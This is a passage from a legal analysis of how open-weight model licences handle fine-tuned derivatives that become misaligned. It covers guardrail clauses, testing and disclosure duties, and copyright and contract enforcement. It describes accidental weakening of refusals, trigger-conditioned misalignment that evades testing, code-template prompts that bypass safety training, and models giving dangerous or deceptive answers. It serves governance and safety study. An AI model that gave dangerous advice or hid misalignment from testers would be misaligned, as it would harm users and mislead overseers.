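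NVIDIA still uses the word "guardrail" this way. Its August 2026 overview describes Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a separate model with 4 billion parameters, as a guardrail for text and images. The overview also lists it as a source of reward signals for training other models. When developers use it that way, its safety judgements influence the other model's weights. It would be odd to count those judgements as a guardrail when they block an answer but not when another model has learned from them.

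The Cosmos card is also limited evidence because it concerns one family of video models. The licence covers language models too, and "guardrail" could mean something else for them.

A licensor might instead call a trained refusal a "technical limitation", which the clause also protects. But almost any shortcoming limits a model. Teaching a model Danish removes a limitation, for example, yet the licence leaves people "free to create and distribute Derivative Models". "Technical limitation" must therefore mean a restriction that NVIDIA imposed deliberately, which again raises the question of whether safety training is such a restriction.

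The narrow reading seems clearly better for Cosmos and somewhat better for other models. Courts commonly resolve real ambiguity in a standard contract against the party that wrote it, and they may be reluctant to end someone's rights automatically because of an undefined word. But the broad reading is plausible enough that a careful company would not want to build a product that relies on the narrow one.

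### Whether an accident can weaken a guardrail

Even if trained refusals count as safeguards, a clause against bypassing, disabling or circumventing them may not cover a tuner who weakened them unintentionally, because people normally do those things on purpose. The phrase "reduce the efficacy of" describes a result, so it can cover accidental weakening too.

A tuner could reply that the phrase appears in a list of deliberate acts and should also be limited to deliberate acts. The phrase would still have a purpose on that reading, because it would cover someone who deliberately weakened a guardrail without disabling it. NVIDIA's best answer is that the clause does not mention intention, although a mention would have been easy to add.

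The clause also does not specify a test, a baseline or how much change matters. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's refusal rate at least slightly, and the model may refuse more requests of one kind and fewer of another. Because rights end automatically, a tuner could lose the licence through a small drop in refusals while both the tuner and NVIDIA still believed it was in force.

On the broad reading, the January and April 2025 versions would have ended the rights of many people who fine-tuned models harmlessly. The clause would have applied equally to someone whose model lost a few refusals because they trained it on harmless mathematics problems and to someone who removed every refusal on purpose.

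The October exception makes the broad reading more reasonable. A developer who expects fine-tuning to weaken the safeguards somewhat can add a filter, and the phrase "appropriate for your use case" leaves room for specialised models. A tool for pharmacists, for instance, may need to provide information about lethal doses that a general chatbot should not.

The exception mainly helps people who know they have a problem. A tuner who doesn't realise that the refusals have weakened has no reason to replace them, and would meet the exception only by luck, if the product already runs behind a content filter. The exception is also harder to use for tuners who publish only weights, because they can supply a filter with the download but cannot make anyone run it. The licence also doesn't settle whether a separate filter is "substantially similar" to a trained refusal. The two work quite differently,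 though they may block the same requests.

### The worked case under both readings

Meta's and Google's clauses do not apply to the worked case, because nobody in it was trying to defeat a safety measure. Whether NVIDIA's clause applies depends on what counts as a guardrail.

On the narrow reading, nobody has broken the clause, even though the tuned model shows emergent misalignment. The licensor published weights with trained refusals but no separate filter, and this reading doesn't count trained refusals as a guardrail, so there was no guardrail to weaken.

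The result could change if NVIDIA had supplied a filter for the model's answers and the tuner had published the new weights without it. NVIDIA could then argue that the tuner had disabled a guardrail. This argument would be weaker against the deployer, who never received the filter.

In that version of the case, the narrow reading would protect a useful safeguard. A filter that checks answers can block dangerous advice regardless of why the model gave it, so it may work against accidental misalignment as well as misuse. A filter that checks only the user's request would not help, because the question was harmless. NVIDIA warns that its Cosmos guardrail can misclassify toxic or offensive content as safe, and a general-purpose text filter could also miss advice that is dangerous only because a dose or a temperature is wrong.

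On the broad reading, the outcome depends on whether the tuned model still refuses dangerous requests, which the worked case does not specify. If its refusals have weakened and accidental weakening counts, the tuner's rights ended during training, before publication. The October exception would not help, because the tuner added no replacement safeguard.

But the model's refusals may be intact, as they were in the misaligned GPT-4o model that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code. Such a model would comply with the clause while giving dangerous answers to harmless questions. The broad reading can therefore end the rights of someone whose mathematics tutor refuses slightly less often, while leaving alone someone whose chatbot endangers its users.

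To cover emergent misalignment reliably, "guardrail" would have to include everything the licensor did to make the model honest and harmless. Kaplan's view that emergent misalignment is the erosion of existing alignment gives this reading some support, but it strains the word's ordinary meaning. A guardrail blocks something, and the model was supposed to answer the user's everyday question. Under this reading, a tuner could also lose the licence because a model had become slightly more prone to flattery.

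The second person's position depends on which NVIDIA licence applies. The Open Model License protects guardrails "contained in the Model", meaning the model NVIDIA itself shared. The Community Model License also protects guardrails in derivatives. Suppose the tuner had noticed the misalignment and added a filter before publishing, and the second person had left the filter out of the merge. That omission would probably breach the Community Model License. Under the Open Model License, the second person could argue that the filter was never part of NVIDIA's model.

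The deployer might have weakened the safeguards without changing any weights, by using a code-like system prompt of the kind Dubiński and colleagues tested. On the broadest reading, such a prompt bypasses the model's safety training, even though the deployer only wanted tidy formatting. An ordinary use of the model could then be grounds for termination, which is another reason to doubt that reading.

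The October 2025 wording at least sets a sensible standard for a derivative, which is that its safeguards be as good as the original's for its new use. A developer who fine-tunes the model can check this only by testing both models, which the clause does not require.

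## Duties to test, document and disclose

Like NVIDIA's clause, the Llama, Gemma, BigScience and BigCode terms do not require a safety test. Under all of them, the tuner in the worked case may publish the new model after testing only its coding skill.

The licensor's tests cannot fill this gap because they concern the model the licensor released. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how a model can pass its evaluation and then have derivatives that would have failed it, with no mechanism for evaluating them before people use them. That paper is mainly about people who remove safety training on purpose, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists accidental removal as a separate risk.

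### Advice and binding terms

Developers recommend good practice to tuners, but a recommendation is binding only if the licence makes it a term. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta tells people that they "should" use the best practices in its Developer Use Guide, but that they "must" supply a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama". Meta does not mention the guide in the binding acceptable use policy for Llama 4, so a tuner who ignores the guide doesn't breach that policy.

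The guide might still matter outside the licence. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) suggest in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that voluntary government guidance could affect how courts assess whether a developer took reasonable care. A licensor's guide could plausibly have a similar but weaker effect, which would help an injured user suing the tuner more than a licensor trying to enforce a contract.

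One sentence in BigCode's licence looks more like a duty, although it is part of the warranty disclaimer. Under paragraph 10, licensees are "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or sharing" the model and its modifications. The main effect is that a licensee cannot blame BigCode if the model turns out to be unsuitable. A tuner who shares a model without considering whether it is appropriate to do so takes a risk but does not clearly breach an obligation.

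BigCode's licence gives model cards a limited legal role, though they are not contracts. Anyone who shares the model must keep its existing documentation, including the card. If the card recommends testing every derivative, they must pass that advice on with the model, but nobody has to follow it.

### Whether a duty to document implies a duty to test

Anyone who shares a modified StarCoder must also add documentation "of the same or better quality" about the changes. BigCode explains in its FAQ that the new documentation must cover at least the same characteristics as the original's, with similar accuracy. A fine-tuned StarCoder therefore needs a card with the same sections as the original card, plus a description of the changes.

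Suppose a licensor's card reports that the original model gave toxic answers to 2% of test prompts. The tuner cannot copy that figure, because it describes a different model, and omitting it would drop a characteristic that the original card covered. The tuner would have to repeat the test to supply a new figure of similar accuracy. On this reading, the duty to document requires the tuner to repeat every safety evaluation in the original card.

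The text of the licence gives this reading less support. It calls for documentation of "the changes made", and a tuner can describe a dataset and a learning rate without measuring their effect on the model. It also defines the agreement as "this document", so the FAQ is not part of it, although a court might consult the FAQ to interpret an unclear phrase. A tuner could also keep the section on safety and accurately write "not evaluated" in it.

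The clause probably requires the tuner to cover the same subjects honestly, but not to repeat the tests. Even that would help in the worked case, because if the tuner wrote in the card that nobody had tested the model outside coding, the second person and the deployer would have a reason to test it themselves. The deployer must also provide documentation, because offering the chatbot to the public counts as sharing a modification.

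Even on the broad reading, the duty is only as demanding as the original model's card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* surveyed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 498 had a model card and 376 had safety-specific fields. More popular models did not have better documentation. Many safety sections only warned that a model might produce harmful content, without explaining what anyone had tested. A tuner can match a card like that without measuring anything.

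A licensor could use the same mechanism to raise the standard by publishing detailed safety results in its own card, along with the questions and scoring code. Under the FAQ's reading, anyone who shared a derivative would then have to provide similar detail. This would create a testing duty indirectly, and a clause that explicitly required the tests would be easier to enforce.

### "Known dangers" and the untested model

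Item 4 of the Llama 4 policy forbids licensees to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their AI system. Meta defines neither "known" nor "appropriately". The clause gives tuners a reason not to test their models. Suppose one tuner asks a new model 600 questions and receives four dangerous answers, while another publishes an equally bad model without testing it. The first tuner now knows of a danger and may have to publish a warning that puts people off the model, but the second knows of no danger and so has nothing to disclose.

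The words "end users" leave another gap. A tuner usually passes the model to other developers, and only the deployer deals with the public. Even a tuner who knew about the dangerous advice could argue that the clause did not require a warning to the deployer, who would then have nothing to pass on. Meta asks people to report problems that could lead to a violation and provides an address for reporting risky content. But this is only a request, beginning with "please", and the reports go to Meta, not to the tuner.

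Drafters often address convenient ignorance by including constructive knowledge, meaning what a person ought to have known. Meta could change "known dangers" to "dangers you know or reasonably should know about". Careless fine-tuners could then no longer use their failure to ask questions as an excuse.

Under a constructive knowledge standard, someone would still have to decide what a reasonable tuner would have found, which depends on which tests a reasonable tuner would have run. A court might well expect a tuner to check for weakened refusals, but probably not for broad misalignment after training on a coding dataset with hidden flaws. The standard would therefore imply a duty to test without specifying the tests, and tuners would learn what it required only after a dispute.

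A general warning that fine-tuning may have reduced the model's safety would also be enough to satisfy the revised clause. Such a warning is true of almost every derivative, so it would not help a deployer choose between them.

A simpler fix would be to require tuners to disclose tests instead of dangers. They would list the safety tests they ran, with the results, or state that they ran none. Tuners always know what tests they ran, so they could no longer plead ignorance, and the statement would take only a few lines. The statement should go to every recipient, not just end users.

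### AI2's impact reports

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute, tried a binding disclosure duty in its ImpACT licences. *The AI2 ImpACT License Project*, by Dumas, Nam and colleagues, explains that AI2 chose the terms for each model or dataset by its risk, not its type. A group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists rated the risk as low, medium or high. According to AI2's summary of the licences, people could distribute low-risk items and their derivatives, but only the derivatives of medium-risk items. They could not distribute high-risk items or their derivatives.

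AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) required anyone about to release a derivative to complete a Derivative Impact Report, telling AI2 the derivative's intended uses. They could use AI2's form or report in writing, and AI2 could publish the answer. Dumas and colleagues list energy use, funding and the origin of the data as further topics. AI2 designed the form to take a few minutes and relied on people to answer honestly.

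The licence protected people who answered candidly by ending a licensee's rights if the licensee sued someone over information in that person's report. For other material breaches, AI2 could terminate the licence only after giving the licensee notice and 30 days to fix the breach. Dumas and colleagues wanted enforcement to rely mainly on shared norms and less on litigation.

These reports came from the right person at the right time, before release, but they covered a derivative's purpose and what it was made from, not its behaviour. The tuner in the worked case would have complied fully by entering "programming assistant" and naming the coding dataset. The report would not have revealed the problem, though it might have helped somebody trace it later.

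Another ImpACT term came closer to a testing duty. It prohibited fully automated decision-making unless the licensee had done the "requisite diligence" and adopted safeguards, in line with industry best practice, against harmful outputs. This could cover harmful outputs that nobody intended. But a chatbot's deployer could argue that the term did not apply, because the chatbot gives advice and the user makes the decision.

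AI2 used the licences less than it had planned. It released Dolma, a large collection of training text, in August 2023 under the medium-risk licence, and researchers had to provide contact details to access it, according to The Decoder. At least one model on Hugging Face also carried that licence. AI2 had intended the licences for its OLMo language models, but it released the models and code under Apache 2.0 and kept only the dataset under ImpACT, Interconnects reported.

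In April 2024, Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, an open data licence that mainly requires attribution. Ai2 explained in *Making a switch* (2024) that it did so because of feedback from researchers. They were using Dolma in unexpected ways, such as predicting what data closed models had been trained on, and needed a more flexible licence.

The announcement suggests that a licence with several unusual duties can hinder research that its drafters wanted to encourage. It does not mention the impact reports, so it is not evidence that people objected to the form. A mandatory safety test would require far more work from tuners than a form that takes a few minutes.

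### What a testing clause would have to specify

If a clause only required tuners to "test for safety", each tuner could choose a test the model was likely to pass. To prevent this, the clause would have to name the questions, the judge that scores the answers and the baseline model. The EMERGE benchmark is a useful starting point because it specifies all three, but it was built for research, and a licensor would need to change parts of it.

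One such part is the choice of questions. Domingues and colleagues leave out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. A licensor's test should include them, because the licensor would also want to know about dangerous advice from a medical model.

Domingues and colleagues use two language models from different developers as judges and average the shifts that each finds. One judge is available only through its developer's servers, and the developer could withdraw or change it. A licence may remain in force for many years, so it would be safer for the licence to specify a fixed version of an open-weight judge. The choice can decide the outcome, since the answers that Gupta and colleagues rescored would have passed a 5% limit under some scoring methods and failed it under others.

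The clause would also have to specify how to treat incoherent answers. EMERGE excludes them from its misalignment rates, but the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points after fine-tuning. If the clause also excluded incoherent answers, such a model would be assessed on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set.

A fixed limit without a baseline would be unfair on some questions. The untuned models in EMERGE gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of the items on deception, so all of them would fail a 5% limit. The clause should therefore require the tuned model and the licensor's original to answer the same questions, and should limit the increase in misaligned answers.

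The baseline should stay the same for later derivatives. If the second person compared the merge only with the tuner's model, each generation could be slightly worse than the last and still pass. With a permitted increase of one percentage point, a fifth-generation derivative could be five points worse than the original.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a fraction *p* of a model's answers is misaligned. One answer is acceptable with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent answers are all acceptable with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, this probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives

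*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

| Misaligned answers | Chance that eight answers show none | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 14 |
| 1% | 92% | 299 |
| 0.68% | 95% | 440 |
| 0.5% | 96% | 598 |

The 0.68% row uses the rate of misaligned answers Dickson found in open-weight models fine-tuned on insecure code. A tuner who asked such a model eight questions once each would see no misaligned answers 95% of the time. As a rough rule, the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer is three divided by the rate.

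A misaligned answer from a fine-tuned model does not prove that fine-tuning caused it. In Dickson's study, the models gave misaligned answers 0.07% of the time even before tuning. If a clause required 440 answers with none misaligned, an untuned model with that rate would fail the test about 27% of the time.

A better rule might allow up to two misaligned answers in 600. An untuned model that gives misaligned answers 0.07% of the time would then fail about 1% of tests, and a model with a rate of 1% would fail 94%. A model with a rate of 0.68% would still pass 23% of tests. If the tuner could run the test three times and publish only the best result, that model's chance of passing would rise to 54%. The clause should therefore require the tuner to publish the results of every run.

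These calculations assume independent answers to a broad range of questions. A tuner could collect 600 answers by asking eight questions 75 times each, but that would reveal little about a ninth question. The choice of questions also changes *p*, as the original insecure-code experiment showed.

### Why triggers defeat the calculation

A conditionally misaligned model has no single misalignment rate *p*. Suppose it gives misaligned answers at a rate *r* when the prompt contains the trigger, and never otherwise. If a fraction *q* of the test prompts contain the trigger, the rate in the test is *q* × *r*. If none of them do, the rate is zero, however many answers are sampled.

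Dubiński and colleagues measured a misalignment rate of 31.2% in GPT-4.1 when prompts used a code template. If every test prompt used that template, a tester would need nine answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. If only one prompt in 100 used it, and the model behaved perfectly otherwise, the tester would need 959. Because the model is the same in both tests, the difference depends on whether the tester thought of the template.

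A clause could reduce this problem by dividing the testing between the tuner and the deployer. The tuner knows the training data and could put some of the test questions in the same format. The deployer knows the system prompt and whether the chatbot will reason before it answers, and could repeat the test with those settings. In the worked case, this would probably catch a trigger in a code template that the deployer was already using, but it would not catch one that neither party had considered, such as the fishing trip in the recipe experiment.

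### Who pays, and what follows a failure

The tuner would normally pay for testing, and the cost depends on the test. Anyone with the hardware to fine-tune a model can probably generate 600 short answers with it, which the judge must then score. EMERGE is much larger, with 3,202 items and ten answers to each open-ended one. If all the items were open-ended, comparing a tuned model with the original would require about 64,000 answers and, with two judges, 128,000 scores.

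The cost of testing grows with every derivative. If a quantised copy counted as a new model, each repackager would have to test it again. A licensor could reduce this cost by supplying the test questions, code and its own baseline results. Similarly, Williams and colleagues recommend that upstream developers, who make the original models, provide or suggest methods for testing modified ones.

If failing a test ended the licence, a tuner would have good reason to run the weakest test allowed. A ban on publishing failed models would stop researchers from sharing misaligned models for study. A duty to publish the test result with the model avoids both problems and lets the deployer decide whether the model is suitable. Anyone who shared the model further would have to keep the result attached.

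A tuner that discovers the problem only after publication can release a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that such updates work only if downstream developers adopt them. The clause should therefore also require the tuner to put a notice on the old version and tell any recipients it knows about.

### Proposals and objections

Most proposals for duties on tuners are written for legislators or as voluntary guidance, but several could become licence terms. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists re-testing alignment after modification as one measure against the loss of guardrails. Williams and colleagues consider duties to update the documentation, test the modified model, replace altered safeguards and report safety incidents to the upstream developer.

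They also suggest that regulators could require upstream developers to list forbidden modifications or "safe parameters" in their licences. A tuner who stayed within the safe parameters might not need to test, which would suit hobbyists. Schreiber and Goldstein's results with a low learning rate somewhat support this idea. But the random seed also affects the outcome, so safe parameters can make misalignment less likely without ruling it out.

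In their proposed voluntary guidance, Williams and colleagues advise tuners who suspect that a modification has increased risk to assess it before deployment. This is sensible, but it would not help in the worked case, because the tuner suspects nothing. A duty to test for unintended misalignment has to apply whether or not the tuner suspects a problem.

The most detailed proposal is the safety card template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. It recommends, but does not require, that developers of derivatives re-evaluate safety after any fine-tuning, at least with spot checks, and update or replace the inherited card. The template has boxes for comparison with the base model and a section for what nobody has tested. The paper also proposes a revised Apache 2.0 licence in which a model card replaces the copyright notice. Depending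 on the final wording, this could oblige people to pass on a card, but that would not in itself require them to test the model.

These duties could burden developers, and Williams and colleagues warn that regulatory burdens weigh most on small ones, who may leave the market or decide not to comply. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* responds that these documents are for technically capable developers, not ordinary consumers. That response is more convincing for companies than for hobbyists. Many people who publish models do not upload the text of their licence, so they are unlikely to run a 600-answer test because a clause requires it.

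A licensor could exempt small projects. Williams and colleagues mention the number of employees and the computing power used for the modification as possible criteria. Misalignment can appear in very short training runs, so either criterion could exempt the tuner in the worked case. It might be better to require a statement of tests from everyone and a full test only once a model reaches a certain number of downloads, since downloads are a better guide to how many people the model could harm.

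Testing can also give false assurance. A deployer who sees "passed" may stop looking for problems, even if the test missed a trigger or used only eight questions. This is a good reason to publish numbers instead of a verdict. A model card could state that the model gave no misaligned answers to 600 listed questions without a system prompt, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.5% on such questions. Independent audits could check these claims but would add to the cost.

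A third difficulty is that tuners may train their models to pass the test, even without dishonest intent. A tuner whose model fails might add thousands of helpful conversations to the training data, test again and find no problem, although the problem may still appear in response to a trigger. A public test could therefore lead some tuners to make problems harder to detect.

Rewording the questions would help catch models that have merely memorised the test, and Domingues and colleagues designed EMERGE to accommodate paraphrases. A licensor or hosting site could go further by keeping a second set of questions private and running them itself. The clause would then require the tuner to submit the weights before publication.

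## What a licensor can do about a misaligned derivative

To get a derivative taken off the internet after a test shows it is misaligned, the licensor needs a legal right against somebody who controls a copy. Even if the tuner in the worked case has broken a term, the licensor still has to learn that the derivative exists, trace it to the base model, prove the breach, find someone the terms bind and obtain a remedy that covers the copies.

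### Finding the model and proving a breach

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes how OpenAI enforced its terms by closing the account of a developer whose bot imitated Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate. A licensor of open weights has no account to close, so it has to watch for violations and then go to court.

A misaligned derivative is in one respect easier to detect than misuse, because anyone can download a published derivative and test it, while misuse happens on private machines. But popular base models have thousands of derivatives, and the licensor has to know which to test. A deployer's chatbot is harder to examine, because the licensor can talk to it but cannot see its weights or system prompt.

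Tracing the tuned model should be fairly easy if the tuner kept the required name and notices. If not, the licensor can compare the weights, since fine-tuning usually leaves them close to the original values. Merging the model with others makes this evidence less clear, and the licensor can't compare weights when a chatbot runs on someone else's server.

As the earlier sections explained, dangerous advice alone does not prove a breach. The tuner may also be able to show that the original model gave such advice too. Henderson and Lemley found that models answer requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though their developers' terms rule out such uses.

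The easiest breach to prove may be a missing licence, which is unrelated to misalignment. If the tuner uploaded the model under an Apache 2.0 label without the original licence, a screenshot of the page is good evidence. A licensor that wants a dangerous derivative removed could rely on that omission. The tuner might object that the licensor ignores the same omission in many other models. Google's Gemma terms address this objection in clause 4.9, under which Google does not waive a right by failing to use it. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence has no such clause.

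But the tuner could cure a paperwork breach by uploading the missing file, and the model would be as misaligned as before.

### Whether copyright protects the weights

Copyright would be the licensor's most useful legal tool, because it can be enforced against people who never agreed to any terms. If the licensor owns a copyright in the weights, the second person and the deployer need permission to copy them, whatever label the tuner put on the download page.

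Henderson and Lemley, who teach at Princeton and Stanford, think that US copyright law probably does not protect model weights. One reason is that copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material whose expressive elements a machine determined, and it compares a person who prompts an AI system to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist. A model's developer is in a similar position, because people choose the data and the training method but an automated process sets the billions of weights. The other reason is that copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

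The best argument that copyright protects model weights is an analogy with object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Courts protect object code although hardly anyone can read it, and someone who downloads a model copies all the weights, just as a software pirate copies the whole program. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Their reply is strong, but a court could still find that shaping a model's behaviour involved enough human choice for copyright to apply.

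A licensor might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. Collecting everything available on the internet is not creative enough to qualify, and even a carefully chosen dataset is distinct from the weights. The licensor could also train the model to memorise text the licensor owns, then argue that the weights contain a copy. But authors are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their work, so a developer who made this argument would support their case. Copyright probably protects the small program that runs a model, but users can switch to another.

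BigCode's drafters left room for doubt on this point, since contributors grant a copyright licence only "where and as applicable".

Henderson and Lemley wrote about US law in December 2024, so their assessment does not cover later rulings. They cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about copyright in model weights in Canada and the European Union.

### Conditions and promises

Even if copyright protects the weights, not every breach of a licence is copyright infringement. US courts distinguish between a condition, on which the permission depends, and a covenant, which is only a promise. Someone who copies a work without meeting a condition infringes the copyright, while someone who only breaks a covenant still has permission but is liable for breach of contract.

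Henderson and Lemley summarise two appeal decisions on when breaking a software licence infringes copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the court held that terms in an open-source licence were enforceable copyright conditions. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another court held that breaking a licence term can infringe copyright if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as the rights to copy, adapt and distribute the work.

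The licences differ in how clearly they create conditions:

- BigCode's paragraph 4 calls compliance with the use restrictions "a condition to the grants".
- NVIDIA's Open Model License of October 2025 makes all rights "explicitly conditioned" on full compliance with its terms.
- Google lets people distribute Gemma and its derivatives if they meet a list of "conditions", which covers the pass-through duties. Its use restrictions are in a separate clause that begins "You must not use".
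- Meta grants the Llama 3.2 rights in one clause and adds duties in others, with the words "you shall" and "must". These read more like promises.

BigCode therefore has the better wording for a copyright claim based on a forbidden use, but wording alone may not be enough. Under *MDY*, the term must also be connected to copying, adapting or distributing the work. Using StarCoder to harass a colleague, for example, involves no more copying of the model than using it to write a spreadsheet macro.

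The pass-through duties are much more closely connected to copyright, because they apply when somebody distributes the model. NVIDIA's guardrail clause is plausibly connected too, since it limits how people may adapt the weights. A copyright claim is therefore better suited to a missing licence file, and perhaps to a weakened safeguard, than to what a misaligned model does to its users.

The merge also complicates a copyright claim, because the copyright owner has to show that the alleged copy is substantially similar to the original. Averaging two models can change nearly every weight, and a court would have to decide what similarity means for two sets of several billion weights.

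### Who agreed to the terms

A contract claim does not depend on copyright, but the defendant must have agreed to the licence. Whoever fine-tuned the model probably did. Most US courts accept that a website's terms bind a user who had reasonable notice of them, and people who download Llama from Meta's official pages have to click to accept its licence.

If the tuner left out the terms, the second person may not be bound by them. Under the Llama and Gemma terms, using the model counts as acceptance, but courts generally require notice before terms bind someone, and a sentence in a document the person never saw does not give notice. Henderson and Lemley add that contracts do not bind third parties. They also found that a Stable Diffusion demonstration run by the model's own developer on Hugging Face did not link to any terms.

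Courts have sometimes allowed the terms attached to a piece of software to bind its later owners. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would help an AI developer, because courts dislike letting people restrict things they do not own.

If the tuner did not pass on the licence terms and copyright does not protect the weights, the licensor probably has a claim only against the tuner. If the tuner did pass the terms on properly, the licensor can argue that the next recipient saw them and accepted them by using the model. The licensor would have to make the same argument again for the deployer.

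### When copyright law overrides the contract

A valid contract can still fail because of preemption. The US Copyright Act overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that would create rights equivalent to copyright. It can do so even when the material is not eligible for copyright protection, because otherwise a company could use a standard-form contract to restrict material that Congress left free to use.

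Appeal courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many others have followed it. In 2022, another court rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that Genius was only trying to control copying through its contract claim.

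A California trial judge went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X, the social media company, sued a firm that collected public posts from its site in breach of its terms. The judge thought X was trying to build a private copyright system out of standard terms that apply to hundreds of millions of people, and that this conflicted with the system Congress had enacted.

Henderson and Lemley expect responsible-use terms to survive preemption more often than bans on competing with the developer. A ban on impersonation protects privacy and a ban on malware protects public safety, so neither is mainly about copying. Henderson and Lemley think highly specific terms far removed from copying have the best chance.

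Pass-through and naming duties are the terms most closely tied to copying and distribution, so they work well as copyright conditions but are exposed to preemption as contract terms. Use restrictions are weaker as copyright conditions but less exposed to preemption. If copyright does not protect the weights, the licensor loses the copyright claim, to which pass-through duties are best suited, and a contract claim based on those duties may also fail. A duty to test a derivative and publish the results might be more likely to survive preemption, since it requires work instead of restricting copying. Courts have often let promises to pay survive for a similar reason.

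Where a dispute is heard also matters. Google and NVIDIA both choose the courts of Santa Clara County, California, and the Bright Data decision came from the federal district that includes the county. That decision does not bind other judges, and Henderson and Lemley are unsure whether the federal appeal court for the region still follows *ProCD*. BigCode's licence names no court or governing law.

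Other US laws offer little help. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Copyright Office has concluded that evading a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention. They point out that people can get around guardrails by accident while customising a model, so guardrails are weak technical protection. They also don't think that fine-tuning away safeguards counts as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the licensor has already given the tuner access to the whole model.

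### What termination reaches

If the licensor wins, a court can award damages or issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or to stop. Contract damages compensate the licensor for its own loss. In the worked case, the user received the dangerous advice, and the licensor had given the model away for free. The licensor's reputation may have suffered, but that loss is hard to measure.

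An injunction ordering the tuner to take the model down would be more useful. NVIDIA's terms let either side seek one in any country. Meta's terms give California courts exclusive jurisdiction, which is less convenient if the tuner neither lives nor owns anything in California.

The licences also contain remedies of their own. The table compares the Llama 3.2, Gemma and BigCode terms with NVIDIA's licence of October 2025.

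| Remedy | Llama 3.2 | Gemma | BigCode | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the licence | Meta may terminate for any breach | Google may terminate for any breach | No general termination clause, but the grants depend on obeying the use restrictions | Grant depends on full compliance; ends automatically if the licensee weakens a guardrail without a suitable replacement |
| Deletion afterwards | "Llama Materials" | Gemma and derivatives in the licensee's possession or control | No duty | No duty |
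| Remote restriction | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indemnity for the licensor | Claims related to use or distribution of the Llama Materials | No | Only for extra warranties or liabilities that the licensee takes on | Claims related to use or distribution of the model, derivatives or outputs |
| Duty to recall or repair a derivative | No | No | No | No |

Google's deletion clause is clearer than Meta's. A tuner who loses the Gemma licence must stop using and distributing all copies of Gemma and its derivatives that they possess or control. This plainly includes the tuned model on the tuner's page.

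The Llama 3.2 licence requires the tuner to delete the "Llama Materials", which Meta defines as its own model and documentation and "any portion thereof". The tuner could argue that the tuned model may stay online, because the definition does not mention derivatives and clause 5(b) gives the tuner ownership of the modifications. Meta could answer that the tuned weights still contain a portion of Llama. Meta's reading seems better, because otherwise anyone could avoid the duty to delete by fine-tuning for a few steps.

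Neither clause covers the second person's merge or the deployer's copy, and terminating the tuner's licence does not expressly end their licences. The licensor would need a separate breach by each of them and would again have to show that each had agreed to the terms.

None of the four licences obliges the tuner to recall the model, warn the people who downloaded it or repair it. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M came closest to a repair duty by requiring users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. BigCode dropped this requirement and lists the change in its FAQ. The requirement would have helped little in the worked case, because the licensor's latest version would improve the base model, while the misalignment came from the tuner's dataset. A tuner who repeated the same training on the new version could reproduce the problem.

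NVIDIA may update its licence at any time to comply with legal or regulatory requirements, and existing licensees must then accept the new version or stop using the model and its derivatives. NVIDIA could use this clause to require them to test fine-tuned models if a law called for such tests, but not merely because it thought testing was wise.

Under California's AI Transparency Act, as Henderson and Lemley describe it, developers must require licensees to preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that knows a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. A similar rule for misaligned derivatives would give the licensor a reason to act and the tuner a duty that did not depend on copyright. But it would apply only once the licensor knew of the problem, and Henderson and Lemley fear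 that people will have little incentive to comply if nobody enforces the licence.

### Remote restriction and removal by the hosting site

Google and BigCode reserve the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". Google's right is broader because it covers derivatives and hosted services and requires only a reasonable belief that someone has violated the terms. BigCode's paragraph mentions use of "the Model" in violation of the licence but doesn't mention modified versions of the model.

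The licensor has no way to exercise either right over downloaded weights. BigCode admits in its FAQ that the model has "no built-in mechanism" for restricting it. BigCode explains that anyone who offers the model through an online interface can revoke a user's access key. In the worked case, the deployer issues the keys, so the licensor would have to persuade the deployer to shut down its own chatbot.

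The licensor could ask the site that hosts the weights to remove them. The DMCA provides a procedure for this in the United States, but the request has to allege copyright infringement. Meta used the procedure in March 2023 against unofficial copies of its first Llama model. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the requests.

A hosting site can also remove a model under its own rules, without having to decide whether copyright protects weights. This may be the most practical use of a licence. A missing licence file gives the site a simple reason to act, and staff can check for it without running a safety test. The site could remove the tuned model and the merge on the same day if both broke its rules, even though different people uploaded them.

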